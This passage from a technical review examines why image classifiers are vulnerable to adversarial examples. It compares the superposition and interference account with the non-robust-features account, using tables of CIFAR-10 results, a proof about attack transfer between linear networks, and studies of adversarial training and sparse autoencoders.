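To test the idea on photographs, Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers with a narrow layer just before the class scores, so that they could read the class directions from the weights. For each successful PGD attack, they compared each class's overlap with $w_t - w_s$ to the perturbation's effect on that class's score, estimated from gradients, across all classes except the source and target. They left out those two because the attack's aim already determines the signs of their values.

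The table gives the results for CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. Each pixel could change by at most 2/255.

| Dimensions | Average overlap | Correlation of the two lists | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

In one example, an attack that made a truck look like a car also lowered the "horse" score and raised the "ship" score, as the class directions predicted. A ResNet-50 with two dimensions had a correlation of 0.80 and an accuracy of 94.5%, so the pattern isn't limited to inaccurate classifiers.

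Some of the correlation probably comes from the narrowness of the layer. It has only two dimensions, so two numbers determine a shift's effect on all ten scores, and almost any shift that favours the target over the source will affect the other classes in a similar way. If the class directions were evenly spread, random shifts of this kind would give an average correlation of about 0.6. Comparing the attacks with such shifts would show how much of the 0.89 correlation has another cause.

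The last column is a bigger problem for the theory. Going from two to ten dimensions reduced the average overlap by 80%, but accuracy under attack hardly changed. In the synthetic task, the equivalent change eliminated successful attacks. The paper argues that adversarial vulnerability isn't just a lack of capacity, citing the flat column and a steep fall in accuracy on blurred and noisy images as the layer narrowed. But the flat column also suggests that overlap between the final class directions isn't the main reason these transformers are vulnerable. The cause could be interference in earlier layers or something unrelated to superposition.

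In a preliminary test on earlier layers, they passed the activations of an attacked CLIP model through an SAE. Most of the attacks still worked, with accuracy on the attacked images rising from 0% to only 1% or 2% at layers 2, 5 and 8, and to 11% at layer 11. An SAE had stopped most of the token suffixes tested on language models, so SAEs seem to represent these image attacks much better than those suffixes.

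The attacks can still be hard to describe. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, PGD raised the average number of active latents near the end of a ResNet18 from 126 to 351. Even if every latent had a correct label, a full description of the attack could contain hundreds of items.

### When the geometry transfers

An attack that depends on overlaps should work on another model with the same overlaps. Stevinson and colleagues prove this for linear networks. Suppose a rotation or reflection $Q$ turns every direction of one network into the corresponding direction of another, so that $E' = QE$ and $w'_c = Qw_c$. Since $Q^\top Q$ is the identity matrix,

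$$E'^\top(w'_t-w'_s) = E^\top Q^\top Q(w_t-w_s) = E^\top(w_t-w_s).$$

The two networks then have the same best perturbation, even though their activations look completely different.

Networks with different overlaps can respond very differently to the same attack. A second network could have the same five directions in the plane and the same average overlap as the first, but with its classes in the order 1, 4, 2, 5, 3 around the circle. The first network's best attack doesn't change the second network's margin between classes 1 and 2, because the changes to inputs 3 and 5 cancel the changes to inputs 1 and 2. Adding evidence for class 3 favours class 1 in the second network, so the attack that a person could describe doesn't transfer either.

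To test how shared geometry affects transfer, the researchers trained ten networks in each of three conditions, using different random starting weights. In the first, the inputs were independent. In the second, pairs of classes tended to be active together. In the third, the classes formed a circle and neighbours tended to be active together. The table gives the average similarity of the overlaps for six classes in two dimensions, and the share of attacks that transferred.

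| Correlations in the data | Similarity of overlaps | Attacks that transferred |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.18 | 5% |
| Between pairs | 0.47 | 33% |
| Around a circle | 0.92 | 98% |

Strong correlations leave fewer good ways to arrange the directions, so separately trained networks end up with similar overlaps. But the correlations also change the inputs, which complicates the comparison. If neighbouring classes are often active together, more inputs may lie close to a boundary and be easy to misclassify in any network. Comparing more and less similar pairs of networks within one condition would remove this problem.

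Vision transformers trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 also developed similar overlaps from run to run, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.99. Classes that look alike, such as cats and dogs, had directions close together. The similarity between runs disappeared when the transformer was first trained on millions of other images and then fine-tuned to almost perfect accuracy. The classes were about equally spaced, in an order that varied between runs. If the similarity between runs comes from shared difficulty in distinguishing certain classes, very accurate models may have less of it in their final layer.

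A related argument concerns where the attacker makes the change. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, consider two networks that compute the same function using different internal coordinates. Any change to the input affects both equally. A push on the activations generally doesn't, because the same list of numbers points in a different direction in each network. If a random rotation relates the two networks and the layer has $H$ dimensions, the push retains on average only about

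$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}$$

of its effect, ignoring the sign. For 512 dimensions this is 3.5%, and the push is as likely to help the second network as to harm it.

Gupta and colleagues then trained ten ResNet18 classifiers on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random seeds. Input perturbations worked about as well, or slightly less well, on networks the researchers hadn't used to make them. Perturbations of hidden-layer activations rarely transferred, with occasional exceptions at the first layer. This explains why the hidden-layer attacks of 2019 could transfer even though steering directions generally can't. Those attacks changed pixels and used the activations only to guide the search. But real networks don't compute identical functions, so two models can agree on ordinary photographs and still respond differently to a perturbed one, as the two five-class networks do.

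### Patterns that people cannot see

An older explanation starts from the data instead of the network's geometry. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function $f$ that assigns a number to an image. With two classes labelled $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,] > 0$$

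A useful feature is non-robust if an attacker can destroy or reverse its correlation with the correct label by making small changes to the images. For example, a texture too faint for people to see might reliably predict "cat" in ordinary photographs.

To show that such features exist, the researchers perturbed each training image slightly until a network assigned it a different class, then labelled it with that class. To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled, with dogs labelled "cat", for example. A new network trained on these images scored 63.3% on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs from CIFAR-10, where guessing would give 10%.

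In a stricter version, every image of a class got the same wrong label, so a network that relied on the visible animal would give wrong answers on the test. The new network still scored 43.7%. The perturbations must therefore have contained information useful for classifying ordinary photographs.

This gives another explanation of transfer, since networks trained on similar data may learn the same invisible patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five kinds of network on perturbed images made with a ResNet-50. The kinds that learned most from these images were also the most easily fooled by attacks made with the ResNet-50.

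Some attacks don't fit this explanation. The researchers cite perturbations built by Preetum Nakkiran that didn't transfer and gave a new network nothing useful to learn. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such attacks adversarial bugs because they depend on blind spots in one particular set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the invisible patterns are useful enough for a network to learn good general representations from them alone.

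The two explanations are compatible. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature can be robust if the network stores it perpendicular to the directions that decide the class, and fragile if it overlaps with them. Gorton and Lewis suggest that a new network could learn from the mislabelled pictures because the perturbations activate overlapping combinations of useful features. So the training experiment doesn't show whether the weakness comes from the pattern in the data or from the way networks store it.

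### Evidence for and against superposition as a cause

Gorton and Lewis provide experimental evidence that superposition and vulnerability affect each other. Their toy networks compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. When Gorton and Lewis made the features rarer, the networks stored more of them and became easier to attack. With one kind of attack, the correlation between vulnerability and the number of features per dimension was about 0.99. Rarer features also change the test inputs, but the researchers argue that this should make the networks look more robust.

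They then reversed the experiment and found that adversarial training, which includes attacked inputs in the training data, reduced the number of features per dimension. In one comparison, the ordinary network had about twice as much interference as the adversarially trained one.

Vulnerability evidently depends on how the features are arranged as well as how many there are. It dropped temporarily when the networks arranged features in opposite pairs, and the robust networks resisted attacks better than expected from their number of features.

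In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) asked which features adversarial training removes. The experiment used the same kind of toy network, with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones. Adversarial training removed exactly the 70 weak features, even when ordinary training kept all 100. The weak features were 30 times smaller, so ignoring one adds about 1/900 as much reconstruction error as ignoring a strong one. The result supports the idea that robust training removes fragile features, but the set-up made this result likely.

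Gorton and Lewis measured superposition in real networks indirectly. They trained SAEs on several ResNet18 classifiers and found that SAEs with the same number of active latents reconstructed the activations of the more robust classifiers more accurately. They interpret this as a sign of less superposition. Robust training might instead simplify the activations in some other way, although they couldn't think of one that would lower the reconstruction error. They had no method for changing superposition in a real network, so they couldn't test whether reducing it would make the network robust.

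The main evidence against the simple theory comes from Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*. They estimate the number of features from an SAE by calculating each latent's share $p_i$ of the total activation over many inputs. The effective number of features is then

$$F = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i\Big).$$

Four latents with equal shares count as 4 features. If one has 70% of the activation and the others have 10% each, they count as about 2.6. Dividing $F$ by the number of neurons gives the measure of superposition. In toy models, this measure had a correlation of 0.94 with reference values calculated from the weights.

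If superposition caused vulnerability in a simple way, adversarial training should always reduce this number. Instead, the effect depended on the task and the size of the network:

- For two-class problems the effective number of features rose, in some cases to twice its original value. For ten-class problems it fell by up to 60%.
- Among networks with one hidden layer, those with 8 units lost features and those with 512 gained them, even on ten-class problems.
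- In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the number fell by up to half in early layers and rose up to fourfold in deep ones.

Bereska and colleagues suggest that a network with spare capacity can add features that help it resist attacks, while a network without spare capacity has to drop some features.

These results rule out the claim that robust networks always have less superposition, but interference could still be a cause of attacks, because the measure reflects how evenly a network uses its latents, not how much their directions overlap. A robust network might store more features in an arrangement that makes the overlaps less useful to an attacker. The measure also depends on the quality of the SAE. The researchers report patterns they can't explain, such as networks that gained features under mild adversarial training and lost them under stronger training.

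Other kinds of robustness may involve the features very little. Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, trained a transformer on heavily blurred photographs, which raised its accuracy on new blurred photographs from 64.9% to 75.3%. The similarity between its SAE activations for clean and blurred images hardly changed. Blur isn't an attack, so this result is weak evidence about interference, but it shows that a model's performance on altered images can improve without an obvious change in the dictionary.

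### Weaknesses within reach of a describable attack

If the interference theory is right, an attack that people can describe can reveal an overlap between features large enough that adding one or two of them changes the classification. In a linear network, adding a given amount of a feature changes the margin by the same amount for every input, so we can use one successful attack to predict others. This is only approximately true of deep networks, which may be why pasting in an object causes a misclassification on some photographs and not others.

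An attack that people can describe will miss weaknesses made up of hundreds of tiny overlaps between features, patterns that people can't see, and blind spots that don't correspond to any feature. So although SNAFUE failed to find objects that make a model confuse clothing with traffic objects, this doesn't show that a pixel-level attack would fail.

A large overlap between features can come from the training data or, as the igloo attack suggested, from a quirk of one network, so an attack that people can describe won't necessarily transfer to another model. A single object works on a second model only if its feature favours the same class there, and it may keep its whole effect or have the opposite one. A pixel-level attack combines many overlaps, so it should lose a fairly predictable share of its effect if the two models are only loosely similar.

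Adversarial training may make feature overlaps more similar between models. According to *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), classifiers trained to resist attacks become sensitive to similar parts of the input, even when their architectures differ. Standard PGD attacks transferred better among these classifiers than among ordinary ones, and about as well as an attack designed for transfer. An attack can therefore transfer because the models are similar, even if no one can describe the attack.

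The theory suggests a test for describable attacks. A researcher could measure how much an object's feature favours the target class over the source class in two models, predict from this which objects will fool both, and then paste the objects into photographs to check the prediction.
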